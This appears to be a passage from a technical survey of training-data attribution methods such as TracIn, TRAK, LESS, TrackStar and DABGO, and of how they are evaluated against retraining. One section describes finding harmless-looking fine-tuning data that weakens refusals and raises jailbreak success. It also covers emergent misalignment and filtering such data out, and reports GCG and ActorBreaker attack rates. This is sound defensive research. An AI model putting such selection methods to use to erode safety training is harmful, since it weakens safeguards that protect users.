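Replaying a recorded training run shows how an example affected that run. Someone who plans to delete data and retrain needs a different test, because the new network will start from different weights and see the batches in a different order. Researchers therefore test influence scores against networks trained from scratch on subsets of the data. TracIn does poorly in most of these tests, though how much this matters depends on what the scores are for.

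### Seed noise and distributions of networks

Nguyen and colleagues found that the effect of removing one example is often smaller than the difference between two runs with different random seeds. Suppose removing a photo lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.01 on average, and this probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. Estimating the effect with a standard error of 0.005 would take 800 runs with the photo and 800 without it. With only one retrained network per example, even a perfect influence method's scores would correlate only weakly with the measured changes.

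Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore consider leave-one-out retraining noisy but not invalid. Their distributional attribution compares the outputs of many networks trained with and without an example. It can measure the difference as the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the outputs in one distribution must move to match the other. For example, suppose every network trained with a photo gives the correct class a probability of 0.7. Without the photo, half of the networks give 0.5 and half give 0.9. The mean is still 0.7, but each output has to move by 0.2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2.

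To estimate such differences without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several networks on all the data, shift each network's final weights by the estimated effect of removing the example, and compare the outputs before and after. They tested this by removing a group of examples from the training data of a network that predicts the strength of concrete. The outputs of the shifted networks were closer to those of retrained networks than the original outputs were, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance. On MNIST, they also found images whose removal would make the outputs less variable but hardly change their mean, and retraining confirmed this.

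### The linear datamodeling score

Another way to get a measurable effect is to remove many examples at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests whether influence scores can predict the results of training on random subsets:

1. Draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, usually half of it.
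2. Train several networks on each subset and average their outputs for a test example $z'$. For classifiers, the output is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores on $z'$ of the training examples it contains.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between these sums and the averaged outputs.
5. Repeat this for many test examples and average the correlations.

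If $\tau_i(z')$ is the influence score of training example $i$ and $\bar f_j(z')$ is the average output after training on $S_j$, the score for one test example is

$$\mathrm{LDS}(z') = \rho\Big(\big\{\bar f_j(z')\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j}\tau_i(z')\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Suppose there are four training examples, and their influence scores for one test photo are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B, −0.1 for C and −0.4 for D. Four subsets of two examples give these results:

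| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Average output after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| B and D | −0.1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| C and D | −0.5 | 4 | −0.3 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. With only four subsets, a random order would score at least 0.8 one time in six. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, trained five networks on each, and averaged the correlation over 2,000 test examples. The same 500 networks can be used to test any number of influence methods.

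Multiplying all the influence scores by the same positive number doesn't change the LDS, so the batch-size factor missing from TracInCP doesn't affect it. The remaining seed noise lowers the LDS of even a perfect method, so values from studies that trained different numbers of networks per subset are not directly comparable.

The LDS also treats duplicates differently from leave-one-out retraining, for the same reason that memorisation estimates from random subsets do. A random half of the data leaves out the second photo of the rare cat breed about half the time, so the first photo still has a clear average effect. This suits methods like TracIn that give credit to both copies.

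### TracIn's results against datamodels and TRAK

With enough retrained networks, one can estimate influence directly from their outputs. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) fit a linear model for each test image that predicts a network's output on that image from which training images the network was trained on. Each training image's coefficient is its influence score, and a penalty pushes many of the coefficients to zero.

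For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small ResNets on random halves of the data. Each took 17 seconds to train, which adds up to about 59 days on a single graphics processor. On new subsets, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99. This correlation pools many test images, so it is high partly because some images are easier than others on every subset. The LDS avoids this by calculating a separate correlation for each test example.

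Park and colleagues compared their own method, TRAK, with datamodels, TracIn and influence functions. They tested the methods on CIFAR-10, its cat and dog classes alone, ImageNet, and QNLI, a task in which a language model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The table gives the LDS for each method, with the number of trained networks it used in brackets.

| Dataset | TracIn | Influence functions | Datamodels | TRAK |
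|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.056 (100) | | 0.162 (1,000) | 0.203 (5) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.271 (20) |
| QNLI | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.416 (10) |
| ImageNet | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.145 (30,000) | 0.188 (100) |

TracIn's scores were only slightly better than chance. On QNLI and ImageNet, TracIn used one network while TRAK used many. That difference can't explain the results on cats and dogs, where TracIn used 100 networks and TRAK only five. Datamodels can do better than TRAK when they use more networks than the table shows.

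Park and colleagues found that averaging TracInCP over several training runs improved its LDS. Adding more checkpoints from each run did not improve it much, and replacing the dot products with cosine similarities made almost no difference. Garima and colleagues had found that extra checkpoints brought TracInCP closer to the version of TracIn that follows every training step. Both findings about checkpoints can be true, because a better estimate of what happened in one run isn't necessarily a better prediction of what will happen in another.

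### What TRAK changes

TRAK starts by treating the network's output as a straight-line function of its weights near their final values. For a classifier, this turns training into a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the output. Statisticians already have a formula for the leave-one-out effect in logistic regression, and TRAK applies a simplified version of it to randomly projected gradients. For one network, the score of training example $z_i$ is

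$$\tau_i(z') = \phi(z')^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi(z_i)\,(1 - p_i)$$

where $\phi$ is the projected gradient of an example, $\Phi$ contains the projected gradients of all the training examples as rows, and $p_i$ is the probability of the correct class for $z_i$.

The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions that many gradients share. Suppose two training examples have a gradient of (3, 1), two have (3, −1), and the test example has (3, 1). The plain dot products are 10 and 8, so all four examples look like similarly strong proponents. The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing the products of the entries by these numbers before adding them gives 9/36 + 1/4 = 0.5 for the matching examples and 9/36 − 1/4 = 0 for the others. The inverse Hessian makes much the same correction in an influence function, and Park and colleagues note that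 one can also derive their formula from influence functions.

TRAK averages over several networks, each trained on a different random subset, to reduce noise from random seeds and handle duplicates better. On the larger classification tasks, it also sets small scores to zero. On CIFAR-10, using 100 separately trained networks gave a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.355. Using 100 checkpoints from five runs gave 0.329, so reusing checkpoints can save TRAK a lot of training.

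Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analysed how much error each of TRAK's approximations adds to its estimate of the exact leave-one-out effect in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. The formula from logistic regression adds very little. The linear approximation can add an error as large as the effect itself, and projection can add more, so TRAK's exact ranking of the training examples is unreliable. But TRAK can still separate examples with strong influence from those with weak influence if the projection isn't too small.

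The condition matters because projection shrinks strong influences more than weak ones. If it reduces $d$ weights to $k$ numbers, an example's influence on itself shrinks to about $k/d$ of its original size, but its influence on an unrelated test example shrinks only to about $\sqrt{k/d}$. Tong and colleagues simulated this with a model of 200 weights. They divided the 5th percentile of the self-influences by the 95th percentile of the influences on unrelated examples. The ratio was 1.66 for the exact effects, 1.11 after projection to half the original size, and 0.42 after projection to a tenth, where the two groups overlapped.

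These theorems cover only models with fewer weights than training examples, but most neural networks have more. Park and colleagues compressed gradients with millions of entries to 20,000 numbers or fewer and still got useful scores. They found that the LDS fell again when the projection was too large, perhaps because a smaller one prevents overfitting. Tong and colleagues saw broadly the same pattern on CIFAR-10 as in their simulations, but the theory doesn't yet show how large a projection a typical network needs.

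### Removal tests

A removal test deletes the training examples that a method ranks highest for one test example, retrains, and measures how much the prediction changes. It checks only the top of the ranking, which is the part people usually look at, while the LDS depends on all the scores. Removal tests also take more training, because each combination of test example and method needs its own networks. To test their datamodels on 300 CIFAR-10 images, Ilyas and colleagues tried eight group sizes per image and trained 20 networks for each size, or 48,000 in total.

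"Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" looked for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a test image on average. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 images chosen with datamodels was enough, while the best of the other methods needed more than 600. Of these other methods, which included influence functions and the similarity of internal features, TracIn found the groups with the largest effects. Averaging over many networks doesn't seem to fully explain the advantage of datamodels, since averaging feature similarity over 1,000 networks didn't improve its results.

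Park and colleagues ran a removal test on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 highest-ranked training examples, less than 0.5 per cent of the data, and retrained ten times. Removing TRAK's top examples lowered the model's similarity score for the pair by 0.36. Removing the most similar training pairs lowered it by 0.11, and removing TracIn's top examples had no significant effect. They trained the model with Adam, which violates TracIn's assumption of plain SGD, but the experiment doesn't show how much this contributed to TracIn's result.

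TracIn did better in Yeh and colleagues' removal tests with news articles, as long as the scores were computed from the word embeddings or from all the layers. One failed test may therefore be due to the choice of layers as much as to the method.

Removal tests can also show that intuition is wrong about which training data matter. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short texts and tested it on facts from them. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 34 per cent, while removing every text that a benchmark listed as stating the fact lowered it by only 12 per cent. The model may have combined other facts or learned from similar sentence patterns. For instance, a text describing a person from Bulgaria as "Bulgarian" could help it predict the word for a person from Korea.

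### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Zheng and colleagues tested influence methods on diffusion models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on Stable Diffusion, a larger model, fine-tuned on ArtBench paintings. They trained three models for each random subset. The table gives the LDS for held-out images. D-TRAK, their version of TRAK, replaces gradients of the loss with gradients of the squared length of the model's output.

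| Method | CIFAR-10, two classes | CIFAR-10, all classes | ArtBench, two styles | ArtBench, five styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of pixels | 0.079 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Similarity of CLIP features | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.086 | 0.066 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.051 | 0.007 | 0.160 | 0.100 |
| TracInCP | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.178 | 0.109 |
| TRAK | 0.236 | 0.136 | 0.273 | 0.210 |
| D-TRAK | 0.337 | 0.206 | 0.324 | 0.275 |

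On CIFAR-10, TracInCP did worse than comparing pixels, which requires no model. TracInCP did much better on the fine-tuned model, perhaps because fine-tuning changes a network less than training from scratch, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. Using several checkpoints again improved little on a single gradient dot product. TRAK used only one network here and the same loss gradients as the dot product, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the inverse matrix.

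D-TRAK's advantage is harder to explain. A diffusion model estimates the noise in an image, and the loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. Zheng and colleagues computed gradients from a range of mixtures of the estimate and the true noise. The mixture that corresponds to the loss gave the lowest LDS, even though the test measures changes in this loss. Moving away from that mixture in either direction improved the result. They suspect that the loss gradient loses information about how the weights affect the output, but have no proof.

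D-TRAK also did better than TRAK in a removal test. Zheng and colleagues deleted the 1,000 training images ranked highest by each method, retrained, and regenerated 60 images from the same random seeds. On the two ArtBench styles, the median similarity between the old and new images was 0.769 with D-TRAK and 0.840 with TRAK, so removing D-TRAK's top-ranked images changed the generated images more.

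In 2025, Li and colleagues used the LDS to compare parts of a network. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the same two styles, divided the trainable weights into 128 groups, and computed D-TRAK scores from each group alone. Some groups gave a much higher LDS than others. The best were mostly in the later blocks, which increase the image's resolution, and the pattern was similar across datasets and influence methods. A plain gradient dot product counts all groups equally, which may explain part of its low LDS.

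### What TracIn was designed to measure

Garima and colleagues presented TracIn only as an account of one training run, not as a prediction of retraining. To calculate an LDS, Park and colleagues add up the scores of the examples in each subset and use the sum to predict the result of retraining on that subset. They argue that most influence methods assume that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. TracIn's influences do add up this way within the original run, but a network trained on half of the data would follow a different training path and produce different gradients.

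The LDS also measures average behaviour over many networks, so an accurate account of one deployed network could get a low LDS if that network behaves differently from most networks trained on the same data. This does not fully explain TracIn's low LDS, because Park and colleagues averaged TracIn over 100 networks on cats and dogs and its LDS was still only 0.056.

Some uses depend on predicting the results of retraining, such as choosing data for the next model or deciding in court whether an image generator would have produced a picture without a certain artist's work. For these uses, TracIn's low scores on this test are a good reason to use TRAK or to retrain a few models instead.

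Some uses of influence scores don't require predicting the effect of retraining. An engineer can use self-influence to decide which labels to check first, because a person then looks at each one. TracIn can also show at which checkpoints an example's gradient pointed towards a lower test loss, or suggest training examples to read when a model's output looks odd. But someone who changes the data because of these scores, for example by adding more images of a certain style of microphone, is relying on a prediction about retraining and should test it.

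## Gradient tracing in language models

Researchers who apply TracIn to language models mostly use it to choose better fine-tuning data. They have also used it to trace a model's factual statements and unsafe answers back to its training text. The gradient products work as they do for images, but with text, researchers must also decide which loss to differentiate and what to compare each example with.

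### Losses, weights and targets for text

A language model predicts one token at a time, and each token has its own cross-entropy loss. In instruction tuning, a pretrained model learns from requests paired with good answers. Developers usually average the loss over the tokens of the answer $a$ and ignore those of the request $q$:

$$\ell(w, z) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_w(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

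If the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the average loss per token is 0.46. The example's gradient is likewise the average of its answer tokens' gradients.

Averaging over tokens makes the gradient's length depend on the length of the answer, because the token gradients partly cancel. If they had equal lengths and random directions, the average over 100 tokens would be a fifth as long as the average over four. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, found that longer answers have shorter gradients, so dot products favoured short answers and selected much worse training data. Summing over tokens has the opposite effect. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used sums, and their dot products often ranked long, irrelevant passages first. Both groups therefore switched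 to cosine similarity.

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter next to each linear layer. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. Comparing only the adapter gradients therefore takes much less computation. When Xia and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights, the adapter gradients were less than 2 per cent of the size of the model.

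A single test example poorly represents a skill such as answering questions about a passage, so researchers collect a small set of target examples, average their gradients, and look for training examples whose gradients align with the average.

### How LESS selects fine-tuning data

LESS adapts TracInCP to pick data for one target skill from a large mixed pool:

1. Train LoRA adapters on a random 5 per cent of the pool for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each.
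2. At every checkpoint, compute the update that the Adam optimiser would make for each example in the pool. Compress it to 8,192 numbers by random projection.
3. Compute the ordinary loss gradients of the target examples, project them in the same way, and average them within each subtask, such as one subject of an exam.
4. For each pool example and subtask, add up the cosine similarities at the four checkpoints, weighted by the average learning rate in each epoch.
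5. Give each example its highest score on any subtask, and train the final model on the top 5 per cent.

If $\bar g_j$ is the average target gradient for subtask $j$ and $\Gamma$ is the Adam update, the score is

$$\max_j\; \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i\, \cos\big(\bar g_j(w_i),\; \Gamma(z, w_i)\big)$$

TracInCP needs checkpoints from training, but here the real training run can't start until someone has chosen the data. The warm-up run in the first step provides those checkpoints, as well as Adam's running averages, which the second step requires.

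Only the pool examples' gradients get the Adam adjustment, because the estimated change in the target loss is the target gradient times the change in the weights, and the optimiser affects only the change in the weights. The adjustment matters when some weights usually have much larger gradients than others. Suppose the typical gradients of two weights are 10 and 0.1, a pool example has the gradient (5, 0.3), and the target gradient is (1, 1). The plain dot product is 5.3, nearly all of it from the first weight. Dividing by the typical sizes turns the example's gradient into (0.5, 3), so most of the product now comes from the second weight. Unlike AdamW-influence, this adjustment ignores everything that happens after the step.

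Xia and colleagues tested LESS on a pool of about 270,000 examples from four public collections, none of which obviously contained data for the target tests. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TydiQA (questions about a passage, in nine languages) and BBH (reasoning problems). Their target sets had only 285, 9 and 69 examples respectively. Each cell gives the scores after training on a random 5 per cent of the pool, on the 5 per cent LESS chose, and on the whole pool.

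| Model | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5 / 50.2 / 51.6 | 52.7 / 56.2 / 54.0 | 38.9 / 41.5 / 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.4 / 54.0 / 54.5 | 53.0 / 54.6 / 54.3 | 47.0 / 50.6 / 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 / 61.8 / 60.4 | 56.9 / 60.3 / 57.7 | 54.5 / 56.0 / 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the whole pool in five. These models are now old, but LESS is still a common baseline in later work.

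Data selected with Llama-2-7B also helped other models, raising the TydiQA score of Llama-2-13B to 57.5 and that of Mistral-7B to 61.7. Both scores were higher than with data selected using each model's own gradients. Computing the pool's gradients took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes. After that, selecting data for a new target took less than a minute.

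The average score of Llama-2-7B fell from 49.3 to 47.8 with one checkpoint instead of four, and to 46.2 without the warm-up, compared with 46.0 for random selection. The version without the warm-up also had to use plain gradients, because Adam's averages from pretraining were not available, so the missing warm-up may not explain the whole drop.

### Comparisons with random selection

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, a different team (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested LESS and five other methods on two larger pools. One was OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples, and the other was 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. They selected 10,000 examples with each method, fine-tuned two models, and averaged the scores on tests of reasoning, maths, code, knowledge and instruction following. They also made five random selections for comparison.

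| Pool and model | LESS | Range of five random selections |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 55.5 | 57.0 to 59.3 |
| OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | 50.8 | 51.6 to 54.0 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 53.8 | 58.5 to 59.6 |
| WildChat, Llama-3-8B | 53.5 | 52.8 to 54.4 |

LESS did worse than all five random selections in three of the four cases. No other method consistently beat random selection by more than a point. Xia, Yu and colleagues think that variety matters more than quality in pools drawn from many sources, and random selection preserves variety. When they made LESS select from every cluster of similar instructions in OpenHermes, its scores rose by 0.9 and 0.5 points but stayed below those of the worst random selection.

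However, LESS was designed to select data for a particular skill. Xia, Yu and colleagues wanted a model that was good at everything, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target set. Random selection is very hard to beat with such a target, because a random sample already resembles the pool. The experiment is good evidence against using LESS for general-purpose data selection, but it doesn't test the method's intended use.

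*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used LESS with proper targets, choosing 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven tests. LESS averaged 44.2, compared with 40.9 for random selection and 42.2 for random selection balanced across data sources. It scored highest of all the methods on TydiQA but lowest on a coding test, where it scored 19.6 and random selection about 27.

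A simpler method called RDS+ averaged 46.4. It compares texts by the activations in the language model's last hidden layer, averaged over tokens with weights that depend on position, so it needs no gradients. Xia, Malladi and colleagues had tried a similar method that used only the last token, and it usually did worse than random selection. LESS's advantage over hidden-layer similarity in 2024 may therefore have come partly from comparing it with a weak version of that method.

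Ivison and colleagues also had a pool of 5.8 million examples, but they didn't have enough compute to run LESS on it, because LESS needs three gradient computations per example. So neither study shows how LESS performs with a specific target on a pool of millions. RDS+ improved to 50.5 with the larger pool, while four of the seven methods they could run on both pools got worse. Even for RDS+, the extra computation was worthwhile only when they selected roughly 326,000 examples or more.

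### Answer format and gradient similarity

Xia, Malladi and colleagues believed that LESS finds examples requiring the same kind of reasoning as the target. For a Bengali question about a passage, a word-matching method and hidden-layer similarity both selected Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, while LESS selected an English question about a passage. This suggests that gradients capture the task, although the English example probably also shared the target's form, a short answer taken from a passage.

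Task and form are hard to separate in ordinary benchmarks. Tests of factual knowledge, for instance, often use multiple choice, so a score that detects knowledge will select the same examples as one that detects multiple choice. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated task from form by rewriting the same questions in different answer formats.

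They used five benchmarks: TriviaQA for general knowledge, SQuAD for reading comprehension, GSM8K for school maths, ARC-Challenge for science, and CRUXEval for predicting the output of code. They put each into seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

| Class | Formats |
|---|---|
| Two-way judgement | True/False, Yes/No |
| Choice of four options | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d |
| Structured text | JSON, a standard notation for data |

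For 64 examples from each of the resulting 35 datasets, Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the answer and compressed it to 16,384 numbers. They left out the weights that convert tokens to and from vectors, so that shared answer words couldn't directly produce the similarity. They then averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all pairs of examples from two datasets.

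Raw averages are hard to compare, because the gradients in some datasets vary more than in others. Kim and colleagues therefore divided the average between datasets $A$ and $B$, $\hat c(A,B)$, by the typical similarity within them:

$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

Here $c_A$ is the average cosine between the gradients of different examples in $A$. For example, if the average cosine is 0.25 within one dataset, 0.16 within the other and 0.08 between them, the adjusted similarity is $0.08/\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.16} = 0.4$. The adjusted similarity can therefore be much higher than the average cosine between individual gradients from the two datasets.

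Pairs of datasets from different benchmarks had an adjusted similarity near 0.4 when their answer formats were in the same class. Pairs from the same benchmark had an adjusted similarity near zero when their formats were in different classes. By this measure, science questions with options A to D were therefore more similar to general knowledge questions with options 1 to 4 than to other science questions that ask for True or False. The 280 pairs that shared neither a benchmark nor a class averaged −0.001.

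The pattern held for eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion weights. It also appeared at ten Pythia checkpoints, ten checkpoints from OLMo's pretraining (the earliest after only a billion tokens), and each stage of OLMo's later training. A likely reason is that much of the gradient for a one-letter answer pushes the model to produce an option label at all, which is the same for every subject.

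These are averages over whole datasets. Each compares 64 examples with 64 others, which gives 4,096 pairs, and at most 64 of those pairs can be two versions of the same question. Even strong similarity within those pairs would hardly change the average. The experiment shows that a shared subject or skill contributes very little to gradient similarity across formats, but the gradients of two examples about the same specific fact might still align.

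Kim and colleagues then examined the data that LESS had selected, which its developers had released. They sorted the examples by answer format using simple rules, which agreed with hand labels on 27 of 30 examples. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common for BBH, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for TydiQA. Another way of labelling worked reasoning lowers the BBH figure to 1.7, but each target's own format is still the most over-represented.

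Letter answers rose by a factor of 3.7, but only from 0.9 per cent of the pool to about 3 per cent of the MMLU selection. The larger change was in long answers, which fell from 68 per cent of the pool to about 14 per cent of the selection.

Kim and colleagues' result contradicts the explanation that gradients find shared reasoning skills. It is consistent with the gains from LESS because, as they caution, matching the answer format can itself raise benchmark scores. If someone wants a model to know more chemistry and uses multiple-choice chemistry questions as targets, LESS may mostly find other multiple-choice questions. Comparing the selection with random examples in the same format would reveal this. The study covers only English question answering and has only one structured format, so results may differ for longer answers.

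### Finding the text behind a fact

Someone who asks why a model states a fact may want either the documents that state it or those that made the model likely to say it. Chang and colleagues tested how well gradient-based scores find each kind. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and used 5,415 prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:".

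Their method, TrackStar, uses gradients from the final checkpoint. It divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, which the optimiser has already estimated, and projects the result to 65,536 numbers. It then reduces the weight of directions that many gradients share, especially those common to the prompts, because these mostly reflect the wording of the question template. It ranks the passages by cosine similarity to the gradient for the correct answer. The stored gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

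Chang and colleagues evaluated the rankings in two ways. The first was mean reciprocal rank, which measures how high the first passage that states the fact appears. A prompt scores 1 if that passage ranks first and 0.25 if it ranks fourth, and the scores are averaged over prompts. The second was a measure of influence. They trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages separately, recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, and averaged the changes. They first ranked 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia and then all of C4.

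| Ranking method | Wikipedia: reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: change in probability | C4: reciprocal rank | C4: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | +0.35 | 0.003 | +0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | +0.65 | 0.252 | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | +2.11 |

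The changes are in percentage points, and on C4 the two plain gradient methods also include the optimiser's rescaling. BM25, a 1990s search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, was much better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was much better at finding passages that changed the prediction. Even the Wikipedia sentences known to state each fact raised its probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the passages TrackStar retrieved. Park and colleagues had seen something similar when they removed texts and retrained a small model.

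Many of the influential passages supported the answer indirectly. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. For the prompt that Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor who shares his first name, so the model may have predicted the city from the name. When the model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is English, one of the top passages repeated a notice that an entry was "only available in English". Other results were noise, such as a gaming podcast for a question about Cadillac.

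With larger models and longer training, TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that state the fact. This suggests that better models rely more on direct statements, though the gap remained large. Very common facts were an exception, perhaps because the models learned them early and their gradients were tiny by the end of training.

The influence test favours gradient methods to some extent, since both the score and the test concern one small step from the same checkpoint. The test measures the effect of seeing a passage again, which may differ from the effect of first seeing it during pretraining or of removing it. A method that performs well on a small set of candidates can also be useless on a real training set. TRAK had a reciprocal rank of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it about 300 candidates per fact, but 0.001 with 19.6 million.

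### Finding data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, even if the data looks harmless. According to Reddy and colleagues, earlier work by He and colleagues found 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. After fine-tuning on them, attacks on the model succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the examples were lists or maths questions, so a filter for dangerous content would not find them.

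In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues first tested gradients on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They collected such answers from two affected models and compared their gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. The gradient of a random insecure example was more similar to those of the harmful answers than the gradient of a random secure one 86.5 per cent of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4 per cent for a Qwen model, against 50 per cent by chance. Some of this similarity may arise because the fine-tuned model assigns a high probability to both the insecure code and the harmful answers, but not to the secure code.

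They then filtered Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set of almost a million examples, using 43,469 unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF dataset as targets. They grouped the targets into clusters, scored every Tulu example by its gradient similarity to the cluster centres, and removed the highest-scoring 20 per cent. All the gradients came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. They called the remaining data SafeTulu and fine-tuned four larger models on it, three times each.

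The comparisons were training on all the data, removing 20 per cent at random, removing the 20 per cent that a language model judged least safe, and removing 20 per cent with He and colleagues' gradient method, which scores each example by its similarity to harmful answers minus its similarity to safe ones. The table gives the percentage of GCG attacks that succeeded. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

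| Model | All data | Random removal | Language model judge | He and colleagues' method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate for every model. The reported reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and refers to the Qwen model, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. The rates for ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches the harmful subject over several turns of conversation, fell by 3 to 7 points but remained between 36 and 43 per cent. Scores on knowledge, maths and coding tests mostly stayed close to those from training on all the data. The models also didn't refuse harmless requests much more often, so the filter did more than make them generally reluctant to answer.

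The removed examples are harder to explain. The judge removed 15.4 to 15.6 per cent of each of three maths collections, while the gradient filter removed 7.9, 17.2 and 19.4 per cent. The filter more often removed code that had failed to run, simple programming tasks, and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but they stress that they haven't shown this.

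The filter also removed about 40 per cent of the examples in two collections made for safety training, including a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography. The answers in these examples were safe, so the filter seems to have selected them partly for their subject or form. It also removed English conversations more often than those in other languages, perhaps because the unsafe target answers are in English. A further baseline that removed other examples with the same format and language would show how much of the safety gain depends on anything more specific.

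### Moving the model towards and away from an output

All of these methods compute a gradient for every training example. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) instead update the model using the output they want to explain, then measure how the losses on the training data change. The idea comes from the mirrored influence hypothesis that a training example's effect on an output is similar to the effect that training on the output has on that example.

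Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model. One takes ten steps that make the output more likely, and the other takes ten steps that make it less likely. Both take smaller steps in weights that matter a lot for the training data, to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. If $w_-$ and $w_+$ are the weights of the two copies, the score of training example $z$ is

$$\lvert\, \ell(w_-, z) - \ell(w_+, z) \,\rvert$$

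For small steps, this is closely related to a gradient dot product. If the two copies differ from the original weights by $-d$ and $+d$, the difference between their losses is about $-2\,d\cdot\nabla_w\ell(w, z)$, where $d$ is a rescaled version of the output's gradient. Using both directions cancels the error from curvature. For example, if the training loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-2)^2$ and $w = 0$, moving the weight by +0.1 lowers the loss by 0.195, and moving it by −0.1 raises the loss by 0.205. Half of the difference between the two losses is exactly 0.2, which is the gradient's length times the step size.

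Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the published score can't separate proponents from opponents. The sign would be easy to keep, and it would identify proponents as the training examples whose loss falls when the output becomes more likely.

Berdoz and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia abstracts and on books from Project Gutenberg. They generated text, trained each model for one step on the ten highest-ranked training passages, and measured the relative change in the probability of the generated text, whether up or down:

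| Ranking method | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| BM25 | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| Gecko | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| DABGO | 77.7% | 355.1% |

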